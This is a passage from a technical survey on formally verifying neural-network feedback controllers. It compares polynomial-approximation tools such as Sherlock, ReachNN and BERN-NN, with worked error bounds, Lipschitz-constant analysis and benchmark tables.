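ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u.

The 300-neuron controller has three hidden layers and updates u once per time unit. The analysis using output ranges failed after 2 control steps, even from an initial box 0.01 wide. The polynomial method completed all 20 steps from that box and from one 0.1 wide in each variable.

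For this wider initial box, the regression gave

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The certified error was ±0.0178. The quadratic terms together contribute at most about 0.0013, so over this box the network is almost linear. The command itself varies by about 0.4 over the box, which makes even a perfect range enclosure more than ten times as wide as the band around the polynomial.

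The coefficient of x₄ also helps explain why the range method fails. Over one control step, the plant adds u to x₄, so the new value of x₄ depends on the old one with a coefficient of 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. With a range enclosure, the uncertainties in x₄ and u add up instead, and an error in x₄ grows by a factor of 1 + 2.1 = 3.1.

Range methods do not always fail so early on this system. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) includes reachable sets for 20 control steps from NNV, a tool that passes only sets of outputs from its network analysis to its plant analysis. The breakdown after two steps therefore applies to Flow* combined with Sherlock's output ranges. But on another system from the same evaluation, with three state variables and a 500-neuron controller, NNV's plant analysis ran out of memory for every number of control steps tried, while Sherlock with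 polynomials finished in 41 seconds.

### The full evaluation

Dutta and colleagues tested eleven systems with 2 to 17 state variables. They trained the controllers themselves, using model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The networks had up to six hidden layers and about 50 to 500 neurons. Ten of the systems also had an unpredictable disturbance, whose bound ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. For systems that start near the origin, they aimed to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2.

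The polynomial method computed flowpipes for all eleven systems, using degree-2 polynomials to approximate the network. *Demo Abstract* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that passing intervals between the two tools worked on none of them. The table shows six of the systems. The error is the largest certified difference between the network and the polynomial over the whole run.

| System | State variables | Neurons | Control steps | Width of initial box | Largest error | Time (s) |
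|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.00007 | 20 |
| 7 | 3 | 500 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 57 |
| 9 (Tora) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.068 | 37 |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 | 50 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 | 1,081 |

The system with the widest initial box has the largest error. Running time depends on the plant as much as on the network. Bounding the network's error took 80 percent of the time on Tora, but on the car, Flow* took 98 percent. The piecewise-linear functions stayed small, with at most 156 pieces in any control step for the first ten systems.

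Approximating the network with a polynomial avoids the difficulties of treating it exactly. An exact treatment could model each linear region of a ReLU network as a separate mode of the plant and switch between modes, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The analysis would also have to cut flowpipes along the boundaries between regions, which loses precision.

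The 17-variable system is a quadrotor, followed for 10 time units. It is less demanding than one would expect from the number of variables, because eight of them start at exactly known values, the other nine start within intervals 0.01 wide, and the network's command enters only the equation for vertical velocity. The result therefore shows that the method can work with a large plant, but provides little evidence of how it handles networks with many outputs or wide initial sets.

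### Limits

Wide initial sets are the main difficulty that Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. A low-degree polynomial fits the network less well over a large box, while a higher degree makes both the piecewise-linear approximation and the plant analysis require more computation. Trajectories that spread apart before they converge cause similar trouble, because the set of states grows in the meantime. Splitting the initial set helps in both cases but requires more runs. Sherlock split the initial set for the cruise controller in the 2019 competition. The run that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe covers an interval of length 1 for the lead car's initial position, out of a full range of 20. A linear polynomial with an error of 0.12 was enough, and the run took less than four seconds.

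Schilling and colleagues point out that the method accepts only boxes as input sets and that, in practice, the network must have few inputs and the polynomial must have a low degree. Enclosing the input set in a box mainly widens the error interval, because the analysis still substitutes the state's own Taylor model into the polynomial.

The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how long the optimisation takes. In the 2017 experiments, Sherlock had 20 minutes for each of 100 random networks with ten inputs, 250 neurons and half of their connections present, and it solved none of them. It took less than ten minutes on a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons.

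The method also bounds one output at a time, so a controller with several commands, such as the car's acceleration and steering, needs a separate fit and error bound for each. The resulting error intervals don't capture any relation between the errors in different commands.

The MILP requires a piecewise-linear network. Applying it to a sigmoid or tanh network requires a piecewise-linear enclosure of each activation function, which adds another source of error and more 0–1 variables. In the 2019 competition, Sherlock could effectively analyse only networks with ReLU and linear activations. Bernstein approximation avoids this restriction because it uses only the network's values on a grid and a Lipschitz constant.

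## Approximating the whole network by a Bernstein polynomial

*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) removed Sherlock's restriction to piecewise-linear networks two years before POLAR. It approximates the controller with a Bernstein polynomial and uses Flow* for the plant. It works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, and for networks that mix these activations.

### The formula

In one variable, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d approximates a function f on [0, 1] from its values at the d + 1 points 0, 1/d, 2/d, …, 1:

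B(x) = Σₖ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), with k running from 0 to d.

Here C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factor multiplying f(k/d) is the probability of getting exactly k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. These factors are never negative and add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of the grid values. Most of the weight goes to grid points near x.

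With m variables, each variable has its own degree d_j and, in effect, its own coin. Let w(d, k, x) stand for the one-variable weight of the grid point k/d. The weight of a grid point in several variables is the product of its one-variable weights:

B(x) = Σ w(d₁, k₁, x₁) · … · w(d_m, k_m, x_m) · f(k₁/d₁, …, k_m/d_m).

The sum runs over all grid points, of which there are (d₁ + 1)·…·(d_m + 1).

This formula applies to the unit cube, where every variable lies between 0 and 1. A box of states has some other range [l_j, u_j] for each variable, so ReachNN rescales the variables with

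x′_j = (x_j − l_j)/(u_j − l_j).

It computes the Bernstein polynomial in the x′_j, using the network's outputs at the corresponding states, and then substitutes this expression for each x′_j. The expression is linear in x_j, so the degrees stay the same.

Like Dutta and colleagues' method, ReachNN uses the box only to build the polynomial, then substitutes the state's Taylor model into it.

### From grid values to a polynomial

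For the one-neuron network max(x, 0) on [−1, 1], degree 2 needs the outputs at −1, 0 and 1, which are 0, 0 and 1. With s = (x + 1)/2, only the last grid point contributes, and its weight is s². The polynomial is therefore

p(x) = (x + 1)²/4.

The Bernstein polynomial lies above the network everywhere except at the ends of the interval, and its largest error is 0.25, at x = 0. The least-squares quadratic from the previous section needed a band 0.133 wide, about half as wide, but the Bernstein polynomial took three network evaluations and no optimisation.

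With two inputs, take the network max(x₁ + x₂, 0) on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], again with degree 2 in each variable. It has these outputs on the grid:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Let s = (x₁ + 1)/2 and t = (x₂ + 1)/2. The three weights for the first variable are (1 − s)², 2s(1 − s) and s², and those for the second have the same form in t. Three grid points have a non-zero output, so

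p = 1·2s(1 − s)·t² + 1·s²·2t(1 − t) + 2·s²t² = 2st(s + t − st).

At the corner (1, 1), where s = t = 1, the polynomial gives the correct value, 2. At the centre of the square it gives 0.375, whereas the network's output is 0. The error of 0.375 there is the largest in the square.

The polynomial has degree 2 in each variable and total degree 4. With degree 3 in each of four variables, a Bernstein polynomial can have 256 terms and a total degree of 12, whereas a regression polynomial of total degree 3 has at most 35 terms. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this growth may make the method too slow for controllers with many inputs.

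### Why continuity is enough

The formula uses only function values, so the kink in a ReLU is not a problem. If f is continuous, its Bernstein polynomials come arbitrarily close to it over the whole cube as all the degrees increase. Heitzinger proves this in *Multivariate Bernstein Polynomials* (2003) by treating nearby and distant grid points separately.

Suppose the error must stay below some tolerance. Since the function is continuous on the cube, there is a single δ such that its values at any two points closer than δ differ by less than half the tolerance. Grid points within δ of x therefore contribute less than half the tolerance to the error. The function may have very different values at more distant grid points, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total weight is at most (1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m)/(4δ²), which shrinks to zero as the degrees grow.

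This guarantees that some degree is high enough, but finding that degree requires knowing how quickly the function can change, which a Lipschitz constant bounds.

### A bound from the degree alone

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L on the unit cube, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. Fix a point x and pick a grid point G at random, using the Bernstein weights as probabilities. Then B(x) is the average of f(G). The average position of G is x itself, and its average squared distance from x is the sum of the terms x_j(1 − x_j)/d_j. Since x_j(1 − x_j) never exceeds 1/4, this sum is at most (1/4)·Σ 1/d_j. Therefore

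|B(x) − f(x)| ≤ average of |f(G) − f(x)|
≤ L · average of |G − x|
≤ L · (average of |G − x|²)^(1/2)
≤ (L/2) · (Σ 1/d_j)^(1/2).

The second step uses the Lipschitz constant, and the third uses the fact that an average never exceeds the square root of the average square.

Rescaling adds one factor. Moving a small distance in the unit cube moves the state by at most that distance times the largest width of the box. The rescaled network therefore has Lipschitz constant L·max(u_j − l_j), and the bound for the original box is

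(L/2) · (Σ 1/d_j)^(1/2) · max(u_j − l_j).

Huang and colleagues call this the theoretical error, and the tool can compute it before evaluating the network. It is larger than necessary for a long, thin box because it applies the largest width to every variable. Using each variable's own width in the same proof gives (L/2)·(Σ (u_j − l_j)²/d_j)^(1/2).

For a controller with L = 5 and two state variables, on a box 0.1 wide in each variable, a polynomial of degree 3 in each has an error bound of 2.5 × (2/3)^(1/2) × 0.1, or about 0.20. Replacing the network with a constant, its output at the centre of the box, would give an error of at most 5 × 0.071, or about 0.35, because no state in the box is more than 0.071 from the centre. By these bounds, the polynomial, with its 16 coefficients, is less than twice as accurate as the constant. Lowering the polynomial's bound to 0.01 by raising its degree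 would require degree 1,250 in each variable.

The true error is usually much smaller, especially for smooth networks. If the network's second derivative is at most M in every direction, a similar argument bounds the error by (M/8)·Σ (u_j − l_j)²/d_j, because the linear part of the change averages to zero. With M = 5 in the example, this bound is 0.004. ReachNN does not compute bounds on second derivatives, and a ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks.

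Bernstein polynomials converge slowly. The degree-d polynomial for x² on [0, 1] is x² + x(1 − x)/d, so at degree 10 the error is still up to 0.025. As Heitzinger explains in *Univariate Bernstein Polynomials*, the error cannot shrink faster than 1/d unless the function is linear. *Perturbed Bernstein-type operators* (2018) gives a rate of 1/d for functions with a continuous second derivative and 1/√d for functions that are only Lipschitz. The first rate applies to sigmoid and tanh networks and the second to ReLU networks, for which halving the error can take four times the degree.

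The slow rate for ReLU networks comes from the kinks. *On the rates of pointwise convergence for Bernstein polynomials* (Adell, Cárdenas-Morales and López-Moreno, 2025) proves that if a function of one variable is linear on an interval, the error at each point inside that interval shrinks exponentially as the degree grows. This fails at the interval's ends. For max(x, 0) on [−1, 1], the error at the kink is 0.25 at degree 2, 0.12 at degree 10 and 0.04 at degree 100. If the box contains no kinks, the network is linear there and its Bernstein polynomial reproduces it exactly.

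Güntürk and Li (2021), in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks*, get faster convergence by applying the Bernstein construction repeatedly, which takes advantage of higher derivatives in a way that a single application cannot. ReachNN uses a single application at low degree and relies on a better way of measuring the error.

### A bound from sampled errors

The second method divides the box into a grid of cells, with n_j cells along variable j. It evaluates the network N and the polynomial p at the centre of each cell and records the difference. The Lipschitz constant then limits how much larger the error can be elsewhere in the cell.

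Let c be the centre of a cell and x any other point in it. Going from p(x) to p(c), then to N(c), and finally to N(x), the triangle inequality gives

|p(x) − N(x)| ≤ |p(x) − p(c)| + |p(c) − N(c)| + |N(c) − N(x)|.

The middle term is the recorded error. If L is a Lipschitz constant of both the network and the polynomial, each of the other two terms is at most L times the distance from x to c. This distance is at most half the cell's diagonal, so the two terms add up to at most L times the whole diagonal. Taking the worst cell gives the bound for the box:

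largest error at a cell centre + L · (Σ ((u_j − l_j)/n_j)²)^(1/2).

Huang and colleagues call the second term the sampling error precision. This term shrinks to zero as the cells get smaller, so the bound approaches the polynomial's true error. More samples cannot bring the bound below that error, so reducing it further requires a better polynomial.

For max(x, 0) with p(x) = (x + 1)²/4, the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. With 200 cells, each 0.01 wide, the largest error at a cell centre is 0.2475, which gives an error bound of 0.2575. The true maximum error is 0.25, and the formula based on the degree gives a bound of 0.71.

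ReachNN uses the symmetric error interval [−0.2575, 0.2575], although here the polynomial never lies below the network. Recording the largest positive and negative differences separately would take no extra computation and would give [−0.2575, 0.01] for N − p, which is about half as wide.

### Does the polynomial keep the Lipschitz constant?

The proof assumed that L is a Lipschitz constant of the polynomial as well as of the network. Huang and colleagues support this assumption by citing Brown, Elliott and Paget (1987), *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function*, who proved that a function's Bernstein polynomials all keep its Lipschitz constant. That theorem concerns functions of one variable on [0, 1]. Controllers usually have several inputs, and the claim is false for functions of several variables under the Euclidean norm, which ReachNN uses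 to measure distances between inputs.

The slope of a Bernstein polynomial along one axis is a weighted average of the function's slopes between neighbouring grid points on that axis. Each of these slopes is at most L in absolute value, so the average is too. This proves the theorem for one variable. With m variables, it bounds each of the m components of the gradient by L, which only bounds the gradient's length by √m·L.

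A Bernstein polynomial can have a larger Lipschitz constant than the function it approximates. For example, the distance from the origin, f(x) = (x₁² + x₂²)^(1/2), has Lipschitz constant 1. Its value at the first grid point along either axis equals the distance to that point, so its Bernstein polynomial of any degree has slope 1 along both axes at the origin. The polynomial's gradient there is (1, 1), which has length √2.

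How well the Lipschitz constant is preserved depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the coordinate differences, a Lipschitz constant of L limits each component of the gradient to L, which is what the proof needs, so the constant carries over to the Bernstein polynomial. Başcanbaz-Tunca, Erençin and İnce-İlarslan (2016), in *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex*, prove a result of this kind for a family of approximations on a triangle that includes Bernstein polynomials. If distance is the largest coordinate difference, the constant can grow more than in the Euclidean case. *Best constants for tensor products of Bernstein, Szász and Baskakov operators* (2000) studies how much the largest change over a given distance can grow when a Bernstein polynomial replaces the function, and shows that with three or more variables, the smallest factor that bounds this growth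 for every degree equals the number of variables.

The sampled bound itself can also fail. In three variables on the unit cube, let N(x) be the larger of two quantities:

- (x₁² + x₂²)^(1/2), the distance from x to the x₃ axis
- 1/2 minus the distance from x to the point (0, 0, 1/2).

N has Lipschitz constant 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable, built from N's values at the eight corners, is x₁ + x₂ − (2 − √2)x₁x₂. At (0, 0, 1/2) the polynomial is 0 and N is 0.5, so the error there is 0.5. With ten cells along each axis, the largest error at a cell centre is 0.315 and the diagonal of a cell is 0.173. The formula therefore gives 0.488, which is less than the true error. This N is not a neural network, but a ReLU network can approximate it as closely as desired without exceeding its Lipschitz constant, so the formula can also fail for real networks.

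The proof can be repaired by taking √m·L as the polynomial's Lipschitz constant and multiplying the second term of the bound by (1 + √m)/2. This factor is 1 for one variable, 1.21 for two and 1.5 for four. In the counterexample it raises the bound to 0.55, which is valid. Bounding the polynomial's slope along each axis directly from the grid values often gives a tighter bound. At degree 3 in two variables, this takes only 24 subtractions between neighbouring grid points.

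The flaw may have had little effect in practice, because ReachNN uses an upper estimate of L. If this estimate is at least √m times the network's true Lipschitz constant, the original formula is still correct. For two inputs, an overestimate of 42 percent is enough, and the estimates are often looser than that. But a verification tool should not have to rely on a loose estimate to make up for a flawed formula.

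### Computing L layer by layer

If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch distances by at most L₁L₂. ReachNN therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by computing one for each layer and multiplying them.

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds biases, and applies an activation function. The matrix stretches distances by at most its norm ‖W‖, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The biases don't change distances, and the activation function stretches them by at most its steepest slope. Over all possible inputs, that slope is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for sigmoid, so a ReLU or tanh layer stretches distances by at most ‖W‖ and a sigmoid layer by at most ‖W‖/4.

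Huang and colleagues improve on these constants by taking account of the current box of states. Interval analysis carries the box through the network one layer at a time, giving lower and upper bounds on the input to each neuron's activation function. The steepest slope within these bounds may be much smaller than the steepest slope overall:

- The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls off on both sides. If a neuron's input lies between 1 and 2, the slope is at most 0.42.
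- The sigmoid behaves similarly. If the input lies between 2 and 3, the slope is at most 0.105, compared with 0.25 at zero.
- A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative outputs 0 throughout the box. ReachNN sets its row of W to zero before computing the norm.

For a sigmoid or tanh layer, ReachNN takes the largest of these slopes over all the neurons and multiplies it by ‖W‖. It repeats this for the new box at every control step, so the constant can be much smaller for a small set of states than for the full state space.

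The product is a valid bound, but it can be far too large because the layers may not all stretch the same change in the input by their maximum factors. Suppose the first layer computes z₁ = 4x₁ and z₂ = x₂/4, and the second computes z₁/4 + 4z₂. If all the neurons are active, the network computes x₁ + x₂, whose Lipschitz constant is √2, or about 1.4. The layers have norms of 4 and about 4.01, so the product is about 16. The first layer stretches x₁ and shrinks x₂, and the second does the opposite, but each norm gives only the size of the layer's largest stretch, not its direction.

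The calculation can also combine slopes that never occur together. The network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The two neurons are never active at the same time, but either may be active on a box that contains zero, so ReachNN has to include both in the calculation. Each layer has norm √2, so their product gives a bound of 2.

The procedure adds two further sources of slack. Interval analysis ignores relations between neurons, so the bounds on their inputs tend to widen from layer to layer, and wider bounds allow steeper slopes. In a sigmoid or tanh layer, a single neuron near its steepest point also sets the slope used for the whole layer. Scaling each row of W by its own neuron's slope before computing the norm would avoid the second problem. Overestimates multiply across layers, so if each of five layers is off by a factor of 1.5, the final constant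 is about 7.6 times too large.

### How many samples the bound needs

The user sets a target δ for the sampling error precision, and ReachNN chooses the number of cells along each axis as

n_j = L·(u_j − l_j)·√m / δ, rounded up.

Each side of a cell is then at most δ/(L√m) long, so the diagonal is at most δ/L, and L times the diagonal is at most δ.

For L = 5, two variables, a box 0.1 wide and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 5 × 0.1 × 1.414/0.01 = 70.7, which rounds up to 71 cells per axis and 5,041 in total. The tool evaluates the network and the polynomial once at each centre, which takes little computation. The error bound is then the largest error at the centres plus 0.01, whereas the bound from the degree alone was 0.20.

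The same precision with four variables takes 100 cells per axis, or 100 million in total. At a million evaluations per second, each control step would take 100 seconds. Halving δ would multiply the number of cells by 16. The corrected formula for several variables needs more cells, with 86 per axis (7,396 in total) for two variables and 150 per axis (about 506 million in total) for four.

A loose Lipschitz constant greatly increases the number of cells needed. If the true constant is 5 but the layer-by-layer product gives 50, the original formula requires 708 cells per axis with two variables, or about 500,000 in total. With four variables, it requires 1,000 per axis, or a trillion in total. Huang and colleagues evaluated the samples in parallel, and for one particularly steep controller they trained a replacement network with a smaller Lipschitz constant.

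## Cost, steep networks and retraining

ReachNN can handle almost any activation function, but this generality makes it slow. Huang and colleagues tested it on six small plants with two to four state variables. Each plant has four controllers: one with ReLU activations, one with sigmoid, one with tanh, and one that mixes ReLU with tanh or sigmoid. The hidden layers have 20 neurons each, except in benchmark 5, where they have 100.

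| Benchmark | Plant | Control step | Steps to goal | Width of initial box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = ux₂² − x₁ | 0.2 | 35 | 0.1 |
| 2 | ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = u | 0.2 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | ẋ₁ = −x₁(0.1 + (x₁ + x₂)²), ẋ₂ = (u + x₁)(0.1 + (x₁ + x₂)²) | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 4 | ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃, ẋ₂ = −x₁(x₃ + 1) − x₂, ẋ₃ = −x₁ + u | 0.1 | 5 or 10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | ẋ₁ = x₁³ − x₂, ẋ₂ = x₃, ẋ₃ = u | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 |
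| 6 | Tora, the cart on a spring | 0.5 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The task is always to prove that every trajectory ends in a goal box. In benchmark 1, for example, the state starts in [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6] and must be in [0, 0.2] × [0.05, 0.3] after seven time units. With the mixed controller, the flowpipes from an analysis that used only output ranges were growing uncontrollably by step 25, while ReachNN completed all 35 steps and proved the property.

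### Comparison with Sherlock and Verisig

Huang and colleagues ran Sherlock on the ReLU controllers and the first version of Verisig on the sigmoid and tanh controllers. Verisig rewrites each neuron as a differential equation, which works for sigmoid and tanh but not for ReLU. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof, and a dash means the tool did not prove the property.

| Benchmark | ReLU: ReachNN | ReLU: Sherlock | Sigmoid: ReachNN | Sigmoid: Verisig | Tanh: ReachNN | Tanh: Verisig | Mixed: ReachNN |
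|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,184 | 41 | 779 | – | – | – | 589 |
| 2 | 128 | 3 | 280 | – | – | – | 543 |
| 3 | 982 | 139 | 1,467 | 27 | 1,481 | 26 | – |
| 4 | 396 | 19 | 253 | 7 | 244 | 7 | 108 |
| 5 | 5,487 | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | 7,842 | 33 | – | 34 | – | 35 | 10,032 |

On the ReLU networks, Sherlock proved the same six properties as ReachNN and was between 7 and about 460 times faster. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, ReachNN and Verisig each proved six of the twelve properties. Only ReachNN succeeded with the sigmoid controllers of benchmarks 1 and 2, and only Verisig succeeded on benchmark 6. Where both succeeded, Verisig was 35 to 57 times faster. Only ReachNN could analyse the mixed networks, and it proved four of their six properties.

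Three of ReachNN's eight failures have the verdict "No" rather than "Unknown". Two of these are for the sigmoid and tanh controllers of benchmark 6, where Verisig proved that the loop reaches the goal, so a "No" is not a disproof. One of these runs took 32,499 seconds, or about nine hours.

### Proven bounds and true errors

The Bernstein polynomials themselves were often very accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled the controllers of benchmark 2 densely over the initial box, which is 0.2 wide in each variable. The sampled errors were around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks. ReachNN's error bounds for these controllers were 0.009, 0.020 and 0.019.

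An error of 10⁻¹² is about the size of a rounding error, so the ReLU network is probably linear on this box, which makes its Bernstein polynomial exact. ReachNN cannot detect this because it uses only sampled outputs of the network and a Lipschitz constant. Almost all of the proven bound is an allowance for possible error between samples. The same is true of benchmark 1 with ReLU, where the user's target for that allowance was 0.001 and the bound was 0.0009995. Huang and colleagues attribute ReachNN's long running times mainly to the large number of samples.

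The gap is harder to interpret for the sigmoid network. Its allowance was at most 0.01, so at least half of the 0.020 bound must be error that ReachNN measured at the centre of some cell. That measured error is about 100 times the error on the initial box, and presumably comes from a larger box later in the run. More samples would have removed only about half of the bound.

### A steep controller

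Huang and colleagues used a cart that balances a pendulum, a plant with four state variables, to demonstrate the effect of a large Lipschitz constant. They aimed to show that the cart's position is between 2 and 4 after 25 control steps from any initial state in a box 0.05 wide in each variable.

The original controller was a five-layer ReLU network with an estimated Lipschitz constant of 874.5. ReachNN's error bound grew quickly and was useless by step 10. Huang and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first. It had three layers of 50 neurons and an estimated Lipschitz constant of 14.7. Polynomials of the same degree gave a much tighter enclosure for this network.

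To reduce the allowance to 0.01 on the initial box, ReachNN's formula requires sampling 147 cells per axis for the second network, or about 467 million in total. The first network requires 8,745 per axis, or nearly 6 quadrillion in total.

Both Lipschitz constants are upper estimates, and Huang and colleagues use them only as a rough guide to how the true constants compare. The two networks also have different architectures (the original has layers with only one or two neurons), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

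### The retraining loss

Let N be the original network and N′ the new one, with weight matrices W₁, …, W_S. Retraining minimises

(1/n)·Σᵢ ℓ(N′(xᵢ), N(xᵢ)) + λ·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_S‖

over n sampled states xᵢ. The function ℓ measures how far the new command is from the old one. The second term is the layer-by-layer bound on the Lipschitz constant of N′, without the refinement for the current box. The number λ sets how much imitation accuracy to give up for a smaller constant.

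This penalty acts only on the direction in which each matrix stretches its input most. If a layer multiplies one input by 4 and another by 1/4, the penalty reduces the 4 but does not change the 1/4. Huang and colleagues argue that the new network can therefore keep much of what the original had learned.

The guarantee covers only the retrained network. In simulation the two pendulum controllers behaved similarly, but the loss measures their difference only at sampled states, and they may differ elsewhere. Transferring the proof to the original controller would require a proven bound on the difference between the two networks at every state the loop can reach. One could add that bound to the remainder, but computing it by sampling would require the original network's Lipschitz constant, which made the first analysis fail. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the new controller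 and check that it still performs well enough.

*Cocktail* (2021) applies the same idea to a controller that mixes several existing ones. It trains a single student network to imitate the mixture, including at slightly perturbed states, which discourages steep changes in the output. The student had a much smaller Lipschitz constant and used somewhat less control energy in the experiments.

### ReachNN*: faster sampling and built-in distillation

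ReachNN*, a later version of the tool, runs the sampling on a graphics processor, which suits the task because every sample needs the same calculation and none depends on another. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) report that ReachNN* was 7 to 422 times faster than the prototype. The largest speedup was on benchmark 6, where the run time fell from nine hours to 77 seconds, but the tool still did not prove the property.

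On benchmark 1 with ReLU, the time fell from 3,184 to 26 seconds, less than Sherlock's 41. On benchmark 6 with ReLU, it fell from 7,842 to 1,126 seconds, still 34 times as long as Sherlock took. The plant in benchmark 6 has four state variables, compared with two in benchmark 1, and faster hardware does not change how the number of samples grows with the number of variables. Huang and colleagues themselves wrote, when they introduced POLAR, that methods which sample the whole network do not scale beyond a few inputs.

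ReachNN* can also retrain the network, an option called verification-aware knowledge distillation. The user sets a target Lipschitz constant and a tolerance for the imitation error, and the tool analyses the new network instead of the old one. In one example, Fan and colleagues added a region to avoid to benchmark 1 with the mixed controller. The analysis of the original network took 12,718 seconds and returned Unknown, while the analysis of the distilled network took 103 seconds and proved the property. The tolerance was 0.4, so the two controllers could behave differently.

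Distillation also turned the Unknown results for the tanh controllers of benchmarks 1 and 2 into proofs. In benchmark 6, it cut the analysis time from 1,126 to 12 seconds for the ReLU controller and from 1,410 to 674 seconds for the mixed controller. These times exclude distillation, which took 245 seconds on average, but both analyses were still faster with that time included.

Changing how the controller is trained can make a much larger difference. BBReach, the tool in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), was up to 2,500 times faster on one processor core than ReachNN* on 32 cores. BBReach requires a controller that divides the state space into cells and issues the same command throughout each cell, so the analysis only has to look up one command per cell.

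### BERN-NN: two polynomials for every neuron

Later work applied Bernstein polynomials to the individual activation functions inside the network, each of which has only one input. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) computes an upper and a lower polynomial bound for every neuron in a ReLU network, both as functions of the network's input.

For a ReLU whose input interval contains zero, the Bernstein polynomial never lies below the function, so it can serve as the upper bound. Its largest error is at zero, so shifting it down by its value there gives a lower bound. On [−1, 1] at degree 2, these bounds are (x + 1)²/4 and (x + 1)²/4 − 0.25. The tool inserts the polynomials from the previous layer into these bounds. To bound a weighted sum from above, it uses the upper polynomial of each neuron with a positive weight and the lower polynomial of each neuron with a negative weight.

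The tool also needs the range of every neuron's input. It bounds this range by the smallest and largest coefficients of the polynomial's Bernstein form, because the polynomial is a weighted average of those coefficients. This requires no Lipschitz constant or sampling.

In BERN-NN, the polynomial degrees multiply from layer to layer. With a degree-2 polynomial per neuron and three hidden layers, the output has degree 8 in each input variable. With four inputs, each such polynomial has 9⁴ = 6,561 coefficients. BERN-NN can limit this growth by replacing the polynomials with linear ones every few layers, but this loosens the bounds.

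Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues tested BERN-NN on six control networks that POLAR's developers had used. On the first, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.6 for BERN-NN, 3.1 for alpha-CROWN, a leading tool based on linear bounds, and 25 for POLAR. POLAR was about four times faster than BERN-NN. However, the input boxes were 2 to 6 wide in each variable, and the initial boxes in ReachNN's benchmarks are at most 0.2 wide. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which tool gives tighter bounds on the small sets typical of a closed loop.

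In *BERN-NN-IBF*, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues reduced memory use by storing each polynomial as a sum of products of one-variable polynomials, rather than as a full grid of coefficients. With 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, BERN-NN ran out at 6 inputs, while the new tool could handle up to 25. They also found a better quadratic lower bound for ReLU, x(x + 1)/2 on [−1, 1], which halves the area between the bound and the function from 0.33 to 0.17. On the six control networks, the new tool was two to three times faster than BERN-NN, and on three of those networks it gave the tightest bounds of the four tools compared.

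Both papers analyse networks without a plant. In principle, the closed-loop algorithm could turn their upper and lower polynomials into a Taylor model, with the average of the two as the polynomial part and half the largest gap between them as the radius of the remainder.

### Networks with Bernstein activations

Khedr and Shoukry's *DeepBern-Nets* changes the network instead of approximating it. It replaces each ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial whose coefficients are trained along with the network's weights. The smallest and largest coefficients directly bound the neuron's output.

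Those bounds hold over the neuron's whole input range. For a smaller range, the tool recomputes the coefficients by repeated averaging. For example, a degree-2 activation on [−1, 1] with coefficients 0, 0 and 1 has outputs in [0, 1]. To restrict the input to [0, 1], the tool averages neighbouring coefficients to get 0 and 0.5, then averages those to get 0.25. The coefficients on the right half are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the output lies in [0.25, 1], which is the exact range.

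Khedr and Shoukry tested this in a closed loop, over six steps, on a quadrotor with six state variables and linear dynamics. They trained ReLU and Bernstein controllers with the same architecture on the same data, and compared each computed reachable set with an estimate of the true set from heavy sampling. The sets computed for the Bernstein controller were much closer to the true ones than those that CROWN and alpha-CROWN computed for the ReLU controller. The Bernstein method still gives a range enclosure, because it returns an interval for each output, and a linear plant over six steps is an easy test for this kind of enclosure.

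*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses these networks to work backwards from a target set to the states that lead to it. It encloses each activation between two parallel lines, with offsets computed from the activation's coefficients, and combines these lines into linear bounds on the network's output. Where the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the region and tries again. It returns an inner set of states that provably reach the target and an outer set that contains all states that reach it.

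In one of their examples, they linearised the closed loop for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and merged it into a single Bernstein network. The proven sets apply to that network, and only experiments connect them to the original simulator. The gap is larger than for a retrained controller, because an engineer can install a new controller but cannot replace the robot's physics with a linear approximation.

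## Propagating Taylor expansions through smooth layers

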